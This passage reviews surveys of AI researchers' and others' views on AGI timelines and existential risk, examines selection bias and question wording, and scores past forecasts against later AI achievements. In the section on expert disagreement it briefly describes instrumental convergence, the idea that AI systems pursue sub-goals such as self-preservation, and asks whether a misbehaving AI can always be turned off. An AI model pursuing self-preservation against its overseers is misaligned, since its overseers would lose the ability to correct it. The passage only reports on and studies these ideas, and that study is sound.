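Philosophers who had surveyed their own profession suggested that a field's received wisdom may depend less on what most people in it think than on what most of them believe the majority thinks. Michael and colleagues therefore asked respondents, after each group of statements, to guess what share of the target population would agree, choosing one of five ranges from 0–20% to 80–100%. They then averaged the midpoints of the chosen ranges. The table shows the largest gaps they discuss between predicted and actual agreement, with two more statements for comparison.

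| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques can solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| NLP should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 82% | 53% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmark scores | 88% | 65% |
| Better data and accuracy could solve the main ethical problems | 25% | 47% |
| Most NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 67% | 48% |
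| Most research on explainable models is on the wrong track | 50% | 36% |
| A model that learns only from text could understand language | 51% | 49% |

Some of these gaps may reflect ignorance more than false belief. People with no idea what their colleagues think would spread their guesses over all five ranges and average about 50%. They would seem to overestimate every unpopular opinion and underestimate every popular one, which is what most of the table shows. The guesses about scaling did vary widely.

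Pure ignorance can't explain the result on explainable models, though, because actual agreement was 50% and the guesses averaged 14 points lower. Average guesses were also at least 12 points too low for two statements that the table omits. Half of the respondents thought explicit linguistic structure would be necessary to solve some important problems, and 51% thought the same of built-in expert knowledge. On these questions, NLP researchers really did underestimate how many colleagues doubted that general-purpose learning from data would be enough.

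The guesses may also have been right about the field, and the sample unusual. For scaling, people who rejected the statement would have to have been more than four times as likely to take part as people who accepted it. Academics made up 73% of the sample and were keener than industry staff to draw on neighbouring sciences, but 68% of industry staff still agreed, well above the average guess of 53%.

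Respondents' confidence did not predict their accuracy. Those who were "completely confident" in their guesses missed by 20.9 points on average, compared with 18.5 points for those who were "slightly confident".

These errors can mislead anyone who tries to learn a field's opinion by talking to a few of its members. In 2022, an official who asked NLP researchers whether their colleagues believed in scaling would have heard, on average, that about half did, when only one in six respondents actually did. Michael and colleagues write that the errors can also affect research itself. A young researcher may avoid a topic because they believe reviewers will not value it, and authors may defend at length a position that most readers already hold.

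Respondents' guesses about their colleagues' views can also affect their answers. In a comment on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a participant in a 2020 survey of AI alignment and strategy researchers recalls feeling uneasy about giving 65% to outcomes they expected respected peers to put at 10%. They worried about making themselves or their community seem weird, but gave their true figures, partly because they thought the survey was anonymous. Someone less comfortable might have written 20% or abandoned the survey. If enough people do this, the published results will make the opinion look rarer than it is, which gives later respondents more reason to hide it. People can also exaggerate to draw attention to a view they think others neglect.

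The effect could be large. If a quarter of the NLP researchers who found a catastrophe plausible had ticked "disagree" to avoid looking odd, the true share among respondents would have been 48%, not the reported 36%. There is no sign that this happened, and the gaps in the table are weak evidence against it, because people who adjusted their answers to fit in would have brought the results closer to the guesses.

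### What AAAI asked its community

The AAAI survey accompanied a report on 17 topics in AI research. AAAI's president, Francesca Rossi, chose 24 experienced researchers to write the chapters, and the society's office staff prepared and sent out the questionnaire. AAAI (2025) says in the introduction that the survey was meant to bring in the opinion of its entire community. *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (Jensen, Danks and colleagues, 2025) describes the data as coming from AAAI members. The AAAI report's introduction gives the number of respondents, 475, but not the number of people invited or the response rate.

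Of the 475 respondents, 67% were mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth were students. North America accounted for 53%, Asia for 20% and Europe for 19%, which leaves at most 8% for the rest of the world, including Africa and Latin America.

The most widely reported result concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches the full range of human abilities. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI.

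The 76% figure probably describes fewer people than the press assumed. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* reports it as a share of all 475 respondents. But respondents chose which topics to answer questions about, and many skipped most of them. Slightly over 55% answered on reasoning, 36% on public perceptions of AI and 31% on embodied AI, which covers robots and other systems with a physical presence. About 160 people, a third of the sample, seem to have answered on ethics and safety, since reported percentages such as 49.38 and 71.88 match 79 and 115 answers out of 160. If between 31% and 55% of respondents answered on AGI, the 76% is a share of between 147 and 261 people.

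This adds a second round of self-selection, and its direction is hard to guess. The AGI questions may have attracted enthusiasts, or they may have attracted people who are tired of hearing about AGI and wanted to object. AAAI warns about this bias in its chapter on embodied AI.

Some reports also changed the survey's question. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* calls the mostly academic respondents "industry experts" and replaces "current approaches" with large language models, the technology behind chatbots. "Current approaches" is broader and vaguer. In early 2025, a respondent could have counted new ways of training models to reason as a current approach or as a departure from one.

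Fortune (2025) contrasts the 76% with predictions by the heads of AI labs, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had said that AGI could arrive as early as 2026. The two are at least logically compatible. Someone who expects AGI within a few years, but thinks it will take one more new idea, would be correct to answer "unlikely" to AAAI's question. The survey result is evidence that respondents doubt a method, but it is little evidence of when they expect AGI.

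Opinion on halting AGI research is also easy to misread. The Decoder reports that 70% opposed a halt until safety mechanisms are in place. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* describes the majority as people who either did not support a halt or believed that nobody could enforce one, so a researcher who would welcome a halt but thinks it unenforceable may be among the 70%. Other answers suggest some concern about risk. If private companies develop AGI, 82% want it under public control. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* notes that 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, while 23% prioritized pursuing AGI directly.

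### If more industry staff had answered

Corporate research staff made up 19% of the sample, or about 90 people. They may have been less willing to take part than academics, as AI Impacts found in its own survey. A simple way to test how much this could change the 76% is to count each of them twice, which raises their share to 32%. This assumes that the people who answered about AGI had the same mix of employers as the whole sample.

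Suppose first that industry staff are 24 points less sceptical of scaling than everyone else, which is the gap the NLP survey found between academics and industry staff on whether private companies have too much influence. An overall figure of 76% would then mean that about 57% of industry respondents and 81% of the others were sceptical. Doubling the number of industry respondents would lower the total to 73%, and even a sample made up entirely of industry staff would have a sceptical majority.

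In the extreme case where no industry respondents were sceptical, 94% of the other respondents would have to be, and doubling the number of industry respondents would lower the overall sceptical share to 64%. So a shortage of industry staff can't plausibly have created the majority, although it may have inflated it by a few points.

Neither calculation shows what people at AI labs think. "Corporate research" could mean any company, and if only a handful of the 90 worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, counting them twice would not make their views representative. None of the panel's 24 members listed any of these three labs as an employer, though several worked for companies such as IBM, Microsoft and Sony.

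A difference in willingness to answer could matter more than the mix of employers. If sceptics of scaling were one and a half times as likely to answer as others, the true share of sceptics would be 68%. It would fall to half only if they were more than three times as likely to answer. Attachment to older methods might cause such a difference. Among those who answered on reasoning, 62% thought that a system with human-level reasoning would need to be at least half symbolic, working with explicit rules and logic. People who believe that will naturally doubt that scaling up neural networks is enough. If AAAI's survey attracted too many of them, it overstated the field's doubts about scaling.

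### What a reader can check

The table compares what Michael and colleagues published with AAAI's account of its survey.

| | NLP survey, 2022 | AAAI survey, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Target population | 6,323 recent authors | AAAI's "entire" community, no size given |
| Answers used | 327 | 475, fewer on each topic |
| Share of the population covered | about 5% | not given |
| Comparison with known membership | region, sex, student status | not given |
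| Wording of questions | every statement in full | listed in some chapters, summarised in others |

AAAI's sample is larger than the NLP survey's and represents Asia better, but readers have less information for judging how the mix of respondents affected the results. They can estimate the effect of the NLP survey's overrepresentation of Americans, as above, and Michael and colleagues put breakdowns by group online. AAAI could provide much the same information from its own records. It presumably knows how many people it invited, and its membership statistics would show whether industry, at 19% of respondents, is underrepresented.

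Printing the survey questions also lets readers find faults in them. For the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*, respondents were asked in what way the mismatch between AI's image and its real abilities is hindering research. According to the report, 90% agreed that it is hindering research, but the question already assumed this, so anyone who disagreed had to reject its premise.

Some of the NLP answers can also be checked against events. In 2022, 30% of respondents expected funding and jobs in NLP to fall by at least half from their peak within ten years, and 61% thought it likely that at least one of the five most-cited systems in 2030 would take clear inspiration from the past 50 years of linguistics or cognitive science. The second result surprised Michael and colleagues, because the most-cited systems of 2022 did not seem to meet that standard. The forecast from AAAI's 76% will be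 harder to check, because even if AGI arrives, researchers may disagree about whether it came from scaling up the approaches of early 2025.

A majority of respondents to the AAAI survey supported a public repository of predictions about AI's capabilities, with regular checks on their accuracy. The size of that majority is unclear because the report gives it as 59% but breaks it down into 40% who agreed and 29% who strongly agreed, which adds up to 69%.

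## Surveys of people chosen for their interest in advanced AI

AAAI's members work on every branch of AI, and many rarely think about superhuman machines. To reach people who do, survey organisers go to specialist conferences, AI safety institutes and invitation-only meetings. These respondents probably know the arguments better than most AI researchers, but many chose their job, or attended the event, because they already found those arguments convincing. In these surveys, the average estimate of the risk of an existential catastrophe ranges from 6% among members of a Greek professional society to about 50% among the audience at a book talk at Harvard.

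### Four groups behind one figure

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes a poll that Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013. They asked by what year there would be a 50% chance of HLMI. They defined HLMI as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is a lower bar than AI Impacts later set. Like AI Impacts, they asked for the probabilities of five long-run outcomes, the worst being an existential catastrophe.

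The poll went to four groups. One was attendees of a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI, who were mostly theorists, many of them doubtful of claims of easy progress. Another was attendees of two Oxford conferences on AGI in 2012, who mostly did technical work and wanted research to aim directly at general intelligence. The other two were members of a Greek association of published AI researchers and the 100 most-cited living authors in AI.

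| Group | Invited | Answered | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance of HLMI | Mean chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thessaloniki conference | 88 | 43 | 49% | 2048 | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 111 | 72 | 65% | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek association | about 250 | 26 | 10% | 2050 | 6% |
| Most-cited authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 2050 | 8% |
| All | 549 | 170 | 31% | 2040 | 18% |

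People who knew the survey's organisers better were more likely to respond. Müller had run the Thessaloniki conference, and he and Bostrom had organised or hosted the Oxford ones, while most people in the other groups had probably never heard of either man. As a result, the AGI group made up 20% of the people invited but 42% of those who answered.

This matters most for the estimate of risk. If each group were weighted by the number of people invited, the mean chance of an existential catastrophe would be 12%, and the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome would be one in four, rather than the "about one in three" given in the paper's abstract. But there is no special reason to weight by invitations either, because the Greek association makes up nearly half of the invited list simply by having many members. Weighting the four groups equally gives 14% for existential catastrophe, and counting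 only the most-cited authors gives 8%.

The pooled median date also depends on the mix of groups. It is 2040, the same as the AGI group's median, while the other three groups' medians were between 2048 and 2050. A pooled median can't fall outside the range of the groups' medians, so without the AGI group it would be eight to ten years later. That shift is small compared with the fourfold difference between groups on existential catastrophe.

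The published dates also leave out everyone who ticked "never". Only 4% did so for a 50% chance of HLMI, but 28 of the 170 (16%) did so for a 90% chance. The median year for a 90% chance, 2075, is therefore based on the other 142 answers, and counting the 28 as later than any date would make the median later.

Surveys at different kinds of events can produce very different forecasts. Müller and Bostrom reprint results from a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College that many prominent AI researchers attended. Asked for the earliest date by which machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41% of those who answered said more than 50 years away, and another 41% said never. Three years later, 21 attendees of an AGI conference gave 2040 as the date by which a machine would have a 50% chance of passing the Turing test, which requires it to pass for human in conversation. Passing for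 human may be easier than simulating every aspect of human intelligence, but the Dartmouth question asked for the earliest possible date, which should have drawn earlier answers than a question about a 50% chance.

### Those who refused

Müller and Bostrom worried that people who thought HLMI unlikely, or a confused idea, would ignore the questionnaire. In their letter to the most-cited authors, they asked for answers "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had published a book on the limits of computers in 1972 and gave a keynote in Thessaloniki, refused to take part. He called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time, and said that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided. Dreyfus would presumably have named a very late date or ticked "never", so his refusal shifted the results slightly towards early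 HLMI.

To find out whether others had stayed away for similar reasons, the organisers picked 28 nonrespondents at random, 11 from Thessaloniki and 17 from the most-cited authors, and pressed them by personal email to answer. Three did. The one from Thessaloniki expected HLMI decades later than that group's median, while the two most-cited authors gave an average of 2025, 25 years earlier than their group's median. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that nonrespondents expected HLMI later, though they said the sample was too small to be confident. The sample is also wrong for the purpose, because anyone who felt as strongly as Dreyfus would probably be among the 25 who still did not answer.

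Even if everyone invited to a survey answered it, the results could be biased by who chose to enter the field. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who expect fast progress are more likely to go into AI, and more likely still to specialise in AGI. In a collection of public predictions, the median date from AGI researchers was about two decades earlier than the median from other AI researchers. AI Impacts thinks that selection could explain much of this gap, and that most of the resulting error is in the AGI researchers' predictions. When a few hundred optimists leave a field of many thousands for a specialty, they change the specialty's average a lot and the rest of the field's average very little. AI Impacts concedes that AGI researchers may also know something the others don't, and comparing the two groups' averages can't show whether selection or knowledge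 explains the gap.

### How much one employer can move the mean

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. They included MIRI's research team, people who had recently left OpenAI, and staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, two university institutes and the funder Open Philanthropy. Forty-four answered.

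The first question was how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity had not done enough technical AI safety research. Respondents were to compare our world with one that made an enormous effort, for example with ten thousand top researchers working on the problem for 200 years. The question covers more than extinction, since humanity could survive and still lose most of what it might have achieved. But it leaves out disasters that no amount of technical research would prevent, such as a government deliberately misusing an AI system that works as intended.

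Of the 27 respondents who named an employer, five worked at MIRI. They averaged 70%, and the other 22 averaged about 19% (18.7% before rounding). If m is MIRI's share of the respondents,

mean = m × 70% + (1 − m) × 18.7%

Five of the 27 respondents worked at MIRI, and the mean answer was 28%. If MIRI's share of respondents had matched its share of the people invited, about 17 in 117, the mean would have been 26%. Without anyone changing their mind, the mean would have been 19% if no respondents had worked at MIRI and 44% if half had.

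Seventeen of the 44 respondents named no employer, which complicates this a little. All 44 averaged about 30%, so these 17 must have averaged about 33%. If they answered like their colleagues who named an employer, about five of them worked at MIRI. MIRI's staff would then have had a response rate of 59%, against 34% for everyone else. Their higher response rate would still have added only about four points to the mean.

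Bensinger's decision about whom to invite could have mattered much more than that. AI Impacts can compare its respondents with everyone who published at certain conferences, but there is no agreed list of people who work on long-term AI risk, so nobody can say what MIRI's share should be. The separate averages, 70% and 19%, are more informative than any combination of them.

Comparison with an earlier survey suggests that the share of MIRI staff among respondents noticeably affected Bensinger's results. In August 2020 other researchers wrote to 135 people at AI safety and governance organisations and received 75 answers, which gave a mean probability of 23% for an existential catastrophe due to AI. Bensinger's second question asked about a drastic loss of the future's value because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The mean was 40%, even though the 2020 question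 was broader and also covered misuse. Only one of the 43 people who named an employer in 2020 worked at MIRI. On Bensinger's second question, MIRI staff averaged 80% and respondents with other named employers 28%, so a drop in MIRI's share from 5 in 27 to 1 in 43 would lower the mean by eight or nine points, about half of the gap between the surveys.

The answer format may explain some of the rest. In 2020 respondents chose from a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which could have made low answers look normal. Bensinger let people write any number. His respondents also knew that he worked at MIRI and thought the risk was high, and some may have adjusted their answers accordingly.

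In 2017, Bensinger had publicly predicted that at least 80% of the AI safety researchers at five leading organisations would assign more than a 10% probability to a claim close to the survey's first question. In the survey, 11 of the 19 technical and strategy researchers from those organisations (58%) did so. Bensinger thought that opinion in the field had probably shifted since 2017, but also that the original claim might have been wrong. Someone who works among these researchers can misjudge what they think, as the NLP researchers did when they guessed at their colleagues' views.

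### An invited meeting and a book talk

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs the Summit on Existential Security, a residential meeting for people who work on existential risk. According to CEA's announcement, *Summit on Existential Security 2023*, that year's event was by invitation only and had room for about 160 people. They included grantmakers and others who work on the subject indirectly, and the organisers said they were not trying to bring together the people doing the most valuable work.

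In February 2026, before that year's summit, the organisers asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The 59 people who agreed to have their answers published gave estimates from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. To be counted, someone had to work on existential risk, be invited, accept, fill in the survey and agree to publication.

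The summit's median of 25% is five times the 5% that AI researchers gave AI Impacts, but the two questions differ. The summit's question did not name AI as the cause, and one respondent was mostly thinking of nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. The summit's question also covered only the period up to 2100, which should have lowered the answers.

The organisers acknowledged that the sample was self-selected, but described the respondents as leaders and key thinkers on existential risk and AI safety. One AI safety researcher objected that the invitations favoured a single cluster of ideas, which he thought made up perhaps 30% of the thinking on these subjects. Another critic pointed out that people who worry about present-day AI but do not expect AGI soon often call themselves AI ethicists and would probably not attend.

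Although respondents were selected for concern about AI, they leaned slightly towards spending less on the risk that misaligned AI takes over, while 43 of the 59 wanted more spent on the risk that people use AI to seize power. The survey is more useful for comparing worries within the group than for measuring its overall level of alarm. The organisers had some influence even on this comparison, since the programme and some of the essays they recommended emphasised people seizing power, and some attendees had read those essays before answering.

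*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports still higher estimates from the audience at a Harvard talk in March 2026 that was open to anyone. Soares, MIRI's president, presented *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Kestin, a Harvard physicist, put counterarguments to him on stage. About 180 people came, and 89 completed matching questionnaires before and after the talk.

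Before the talk, the 89 respondents gave an average probability of 50.5% that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The hour-long talk raised that average by about six points, to 56.9%. The audience had started 34 points above the mean of 16% in AI Impacts' survey, probably because few people who thought the danger negligible would spend a weekday evening at a talk about a book with that title.

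Who attended explains only part of the 34-point difference. Kestin and Soares adapted AI Impacts' wording but told respondents to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. They also offered seven answer ranges, only one of them below 5%, and asked the question more than two years later. The respondents were not representative of Harvard either. Only four of the 89 were undergraduates, and half worked outside academia. Before the talk, 93% of the respondents agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates.

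### Whether knowledge produces concern

These samples may be more informative than surveys of AI researchers who haven't studied the risk, if people become worried by studying it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) offers evidence for this view. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and 111 (10%) took part.

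The questionnaire's concepts included instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Respondents who knew this concept better were less likely to agree that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in answers. The difference was larger for scalable oversight, the study of methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among respondents who knew this concept well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others.

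Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research. But the same correlation would appear if people who already fear AI read more about it, learn the vocabulary and then answer surveys on the subject. Field acknowledges that experts interested in safety may have been more likely to respond.

How the survey recruited people could also have produced much of the correlation. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship programme in AI safety that Field also attended. They made up only 9% of respondents, but on a five-point scale their agreement that people overstate the risks averaged 1.6, against 3.3 for academics and 3.6 for industry staff. If they also scored two points higher than everyone else on familiarity with instrumental convergence, and familiarity scores had a standard deviation of 1.3, this group would produce a correlation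 of between −0.15 and −0.2 even with no relationship between familiarity and concern among the other respondents. Recalculating the correlation without the safety researchers would show how much of it remains.

AI Impacts' larger survey also found that researchers who had thought more about smarter-than-human machines were more worried. That difference can't be due to a fellowship, but thinking about these machines may have made researchers worry, or researchers who were already worried may have chosen to think about them more.

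At Harvard, people who already knew the arguments gave about the same estimates before the talk as newcomers did. This seems to be evidence against the idea that knowledge produces concern, though the choice to attend could have hidden a link between the two. Someone new to the subject probably came because the talk's title already alarmed them, while someone who knew the subject may have come out of professional interest, worried or not. If so, the newcomers who attended were more worried than newcomers in general.

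The talk did raise concern among attendees with little prior knowledge. Nine of the 15 gave a higher estimate afterwards, and none gave a lower one. But Kestin and Soares had no comparison group, and they measured the effect minutes after a persuasive speaker had finished, when some people may have felt expected to give a higher answer.

Experiments that try to change what people know have found much smaller changes in opinion. Field randomly gave each respondent one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology and the fourth an ordinary news story about AI. None had a statistically significant effect on their opinions. This is weak evidence, because only 87 people reached that part of the survey, about 22 per text, and the reading took less than five minutes.

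In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them forecasters with outstanding records, and 11 experts who were concerned about AI. The participants read, debated and made forecasts for eight weeks, and the median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so ignorance of the arguments can't explain most of the remaining gap.

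The study is strong evidence against the view that sceptics are sceptical only because they haven't read enough. It doesn't rule out that learning more changes the minds of people with no settled view, because the Forecasting Research Institute recruited participants who strongly disagreed with each other. The institute found the concerned experts through referrals from the effective altruism community and from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

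To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to recruit people who had not joined because of their views, then choose at random who learns about AI risk. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) shows how to do the recruiting. The organisers emailed randomly chosen authors from leading machine learning conferences and told them only that the survey was about AI, not that it asked whether AI systems could have experiences. Of the 9,407 people who received the invitation, 582 (6.2%) took part. Like AI Impacts' vague invitation, this one may still have attracted enthusiasts, but nobody could join or refuse because of an opinion on machine experience.

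Organisers could recruit researchers in the same way and record how worried they are about AI. They could then randomly assign half of them to a course of perhaps 20 hours on the arguments about AI risk, including the best objections, and the other half to an equally long course on something else. Everyone, including people who had dropped out, would answer again several months later. If the first group became more worried than the second, that would show that learning the arguments produces concern, but not that the arguments are right. Organisers could also test the opposite explanation, that concern leads people to seek out knowledge, by asking everyone at the start which course they would prefer. If that explanation is correct, worried people should choose the course on AI risk more often.

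Detecting a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation would take about 250 respondents in each half. At a response rate of 6.2%, that means sending a little over 8,000 invitations, about a twelfth of the number UCL sent.

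## How experts' forecasts of AI have compared with events

Since 2016 AI Impacts has asked researchers about narrow tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay, as well as human-level AI. Some of the dates they gave have passed, and AI has done other tasks long before the expected date, so many of the answers can now be scored. On the whole, the respondents were too optimistic about robots and some games. They were about right on the overall pace in the first few years but later far too cautious, especially about mathematics.

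### The 2016 forecasts, scored in 2023

In 2016 AI Impacts asked researchers by what year each of 32 tasks would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible for AI. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced labs could do the task within a year if it chose to. Levermore (2023) reviewed the list six and a half years later and judged that AI had done 10 of the tasks. The researchers' median answers implied it would have done about nine by then.

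Levermore measured their accuracy with the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

Each forecast is scored against an outcome of 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. They judged the overall pace well, since they would have scored 0.27 if they had expected every task to take one and a half times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every task to take two-thirds as long.

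The researchers were less good at predicting which tasks AI would do first. A forecaster who gave every task a 31% chance, the share of tasks AI had done, would also have scored 0.21. According to Levermore's table, the researchers had given eight tasks at least a 50% chance of happening by then, and four of those had happened. Of the 24 tasks they thought less likely, six had happened. This is only a little better than guessing. Levermore's method rounds most probabilities down, which probably makes the researchers look slightly worse than they were.

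Alexander graded the same list in *Through a Glass Darkly* and found that six of the median dates were too early and six too late. Alexander's list of completed tasks differs from Levermore's only in the school essay, which Alexander counted as done in 2023.

Forecasts in the 2022 repeat of the survey were much less accurate. By Alexander's count, AI accomplished nine tasks earlier than the new median dates and none later. Respondents had given eight of those nine less than a 10% chance of happening so early. ChatGPT came out within four months of the survey's close and accomplished five of the tasks, which respondents had expected to take between four and ten years. Respondents also gave future dates for things that AI had already done. An AI had beaten a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, but the median date for playing at that level was 2027.

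Alexander suggests that many respondents choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, rather than a date. Someone who always says "six years" for a moderately hard task will be right only if asked about six years before AI achieves it, and the 2016 survey may have come at about that time. Between 2016 and 2022, the median forecast for the typical task moved by three years. It would not have moved if researchers had kept to their original dates, and would have moved by six years if they had kept giving the same number of years.

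### Coding, writing and mathematics up to 2026

The largest forecasting errors are in mathematics. In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, a contest for university students in which the best human score that year was 90. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and OpenAI published the proof that month.

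The table compares these and other achievements with the forecasts. The dates for the 2016 and 2022 surveys are the medians in Alexander's article, and those for the 2023 survey come from Grace and colleagues.

| Task | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey | Achieved | Source for the achievement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write readable Python code for simple algorithms | 2026 | 2025 | by 2033 | 2021 | Alexander |
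| Answer easily searched factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | 2026 or 2027 | by 2033 | 2022 | Alexander |
| Answer easily searched open-ended questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2027 | by 2033 | 2022 | Alexander |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2023 | 2025 | by 2033 | 2023 | Alexander |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 2051 | 2027 | by 2033 | 2025 | DeepSeek |
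| Routinely find and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2066 | 2037 | 2045 | partly, in 2026 | OpenAI |
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | not asked | not asked | 2050 | 2026 | OpenAI |

The last forecast was 24 years too late. AI Impacts had given the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, as examples of what it meant. In November 2026, a proof made with AI settled one of them, the Riemann hypothesis.

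The question about theorems required AI to choose which theorems to prove as well as prove them. The best-known results of 2026 are proofs of conjectures that people had posed, so the table counts that task as only partly done. The 2023 date combines two question formats. Among people who answered in the same format, the average barely changed between the two surveys, so the apparent move from 2037 to 2045 does not mean that researchers grew more doubtful.

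Any such table makes the researchers look more cautious than they were. A check in 2026 can show that a forecast of 2050 was too late, but not that it was too early. The forecasts that proved too early are among those with early dates. In 2016 the researchers expected AI to beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds by 2020 and to fold laundry as well as people by 2021 or 2022. By Alexander's account, it had done neither by 2023. Levermore likewise found that AI had progressed faster than expected in text and code and more slowly in games and robotics.

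### How the wording changes the date

In a 2016 survey, as in the 2023 one, people gave earlier dates when asked for a year than when asked for the probability within a set period (usually 10, 20 and 50 years). Researchers asked in 2016 when AI would have an even chance of writing a top-40 song said within 10 years, while those asked for the probability within 10 years said 27.5%. For human-level AI, the first group's median answer was 40 years, while the second group gave a 30% chance of it within 40 years.

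Respondents may take the numbers in the question as hints. A list that runs up to 50 years may lead them to think that 50 years is a plausible wait, while being asked for the year when the chance reaches 50% may lead them to assume that there is such a year. The effect is common but not universal. In the ten tasks Levermore checked, the probability format gave later forecasts for five, the same for three and earlier ones for two.

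Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they give both equal weight. For the mathematics tasks, the format that usually gives earlier dates would have been more accurate. The ten-year period in the 2016 questions ended in the summer of 2026, so AI Impacts could now run a fairer test by scoring both formats on every task for that period, including the tasks that AI still cannot do.

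The gap between the forecast dates for all tasks and for all occupations is larger. The date for occupations was 77 years later than the date for tasks in the 2016 survey, 104 years later in 2022 and 69 years later in 2023. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so machines that outperform people at every task should also outperform them at every occupation, or nearly every one.

Grace and colleagues offer several possible reasons. Only the question about tasks told people to assume science would continue without major disruption. Some people may have thought of physical work only when they read about occupations, or may have confused what machines could do with what employers would adopt. People asked about occupations had also just considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop staff and AI researchers, and named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated, which may have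 brought obstacles to mind.

Asked which job would be automated last, respondents in 2023 most often named one in computing or mathematics, where AI has since made some of its fastest progress. They may have known the difficulties of their own field better than those of other jobs, or found it hard to imagine a machine replacing them.

Wording alone changed the researchers' forecast by 69 years, more than any error in the table. Even if HLMI arrived tomorrow, the size of their error would depend on which of their answers we scored.

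### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

AI researchers know the technology but have no special training in prediction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether people with a proven forecasting record, known as superforecasters, make different forecasts from subject experts. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various risks, who made forecasts, explained them and tried to change each other's minds.

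According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most superforecasters earned the title in earlier forecasting tournaments, and the rest through high accuracy on Good Judgment Open, a public site for geopolitical forecasts. They stayed accurate over several years of geopolitical questions. It is less clear whether that accuracy carries over to AI, because a habit of expecting little change works well for most political questions but badly for a technology that improves quickly.

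Experts and superforecasters forecast how well the best AI models would do by June 2025 on three benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) found that both groups underestimated progress, superforecasters more than experts. The experts had assigned probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the results that occurred on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, respectively.

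No single result was very surprising. If the three benchmarks were unrelated, the chance of all three outcomes together would have been only one in 43. But a general advance in AI raises all the scores at once, and if they always rose together, the chance would be about one in five. The results suggest that the experts were too cautious, but well-calibrated forecasters would sometimes miss by this much.

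The tournament also covered the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. Both groups thought an AI was unlikely to reach the gold-medal standard by 2025, and superforecasters thought it less likely than experts did. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached that standard in July 2025.

The institute found no significant difference in accuracy between experts and superforecasters across all the questions that had resolved by then, many of them unrelated to AI. Yet the median expert in the tournament had put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%.

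In another study the institute announced in July 2025, 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters estimated how AI might affect the risk of a human-caused epidemic. Most of the experts had not expected AI to cross one critical threshold until 2030, but it had already done so in early 2025. According to the institute, recent AI capabilities could make such an epidemic two to five times as likely. The participants had linked the danger to a specific capability, so a mistake about when AI would reach it directly affects the estimate of risk.

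### A panel that answers again and again

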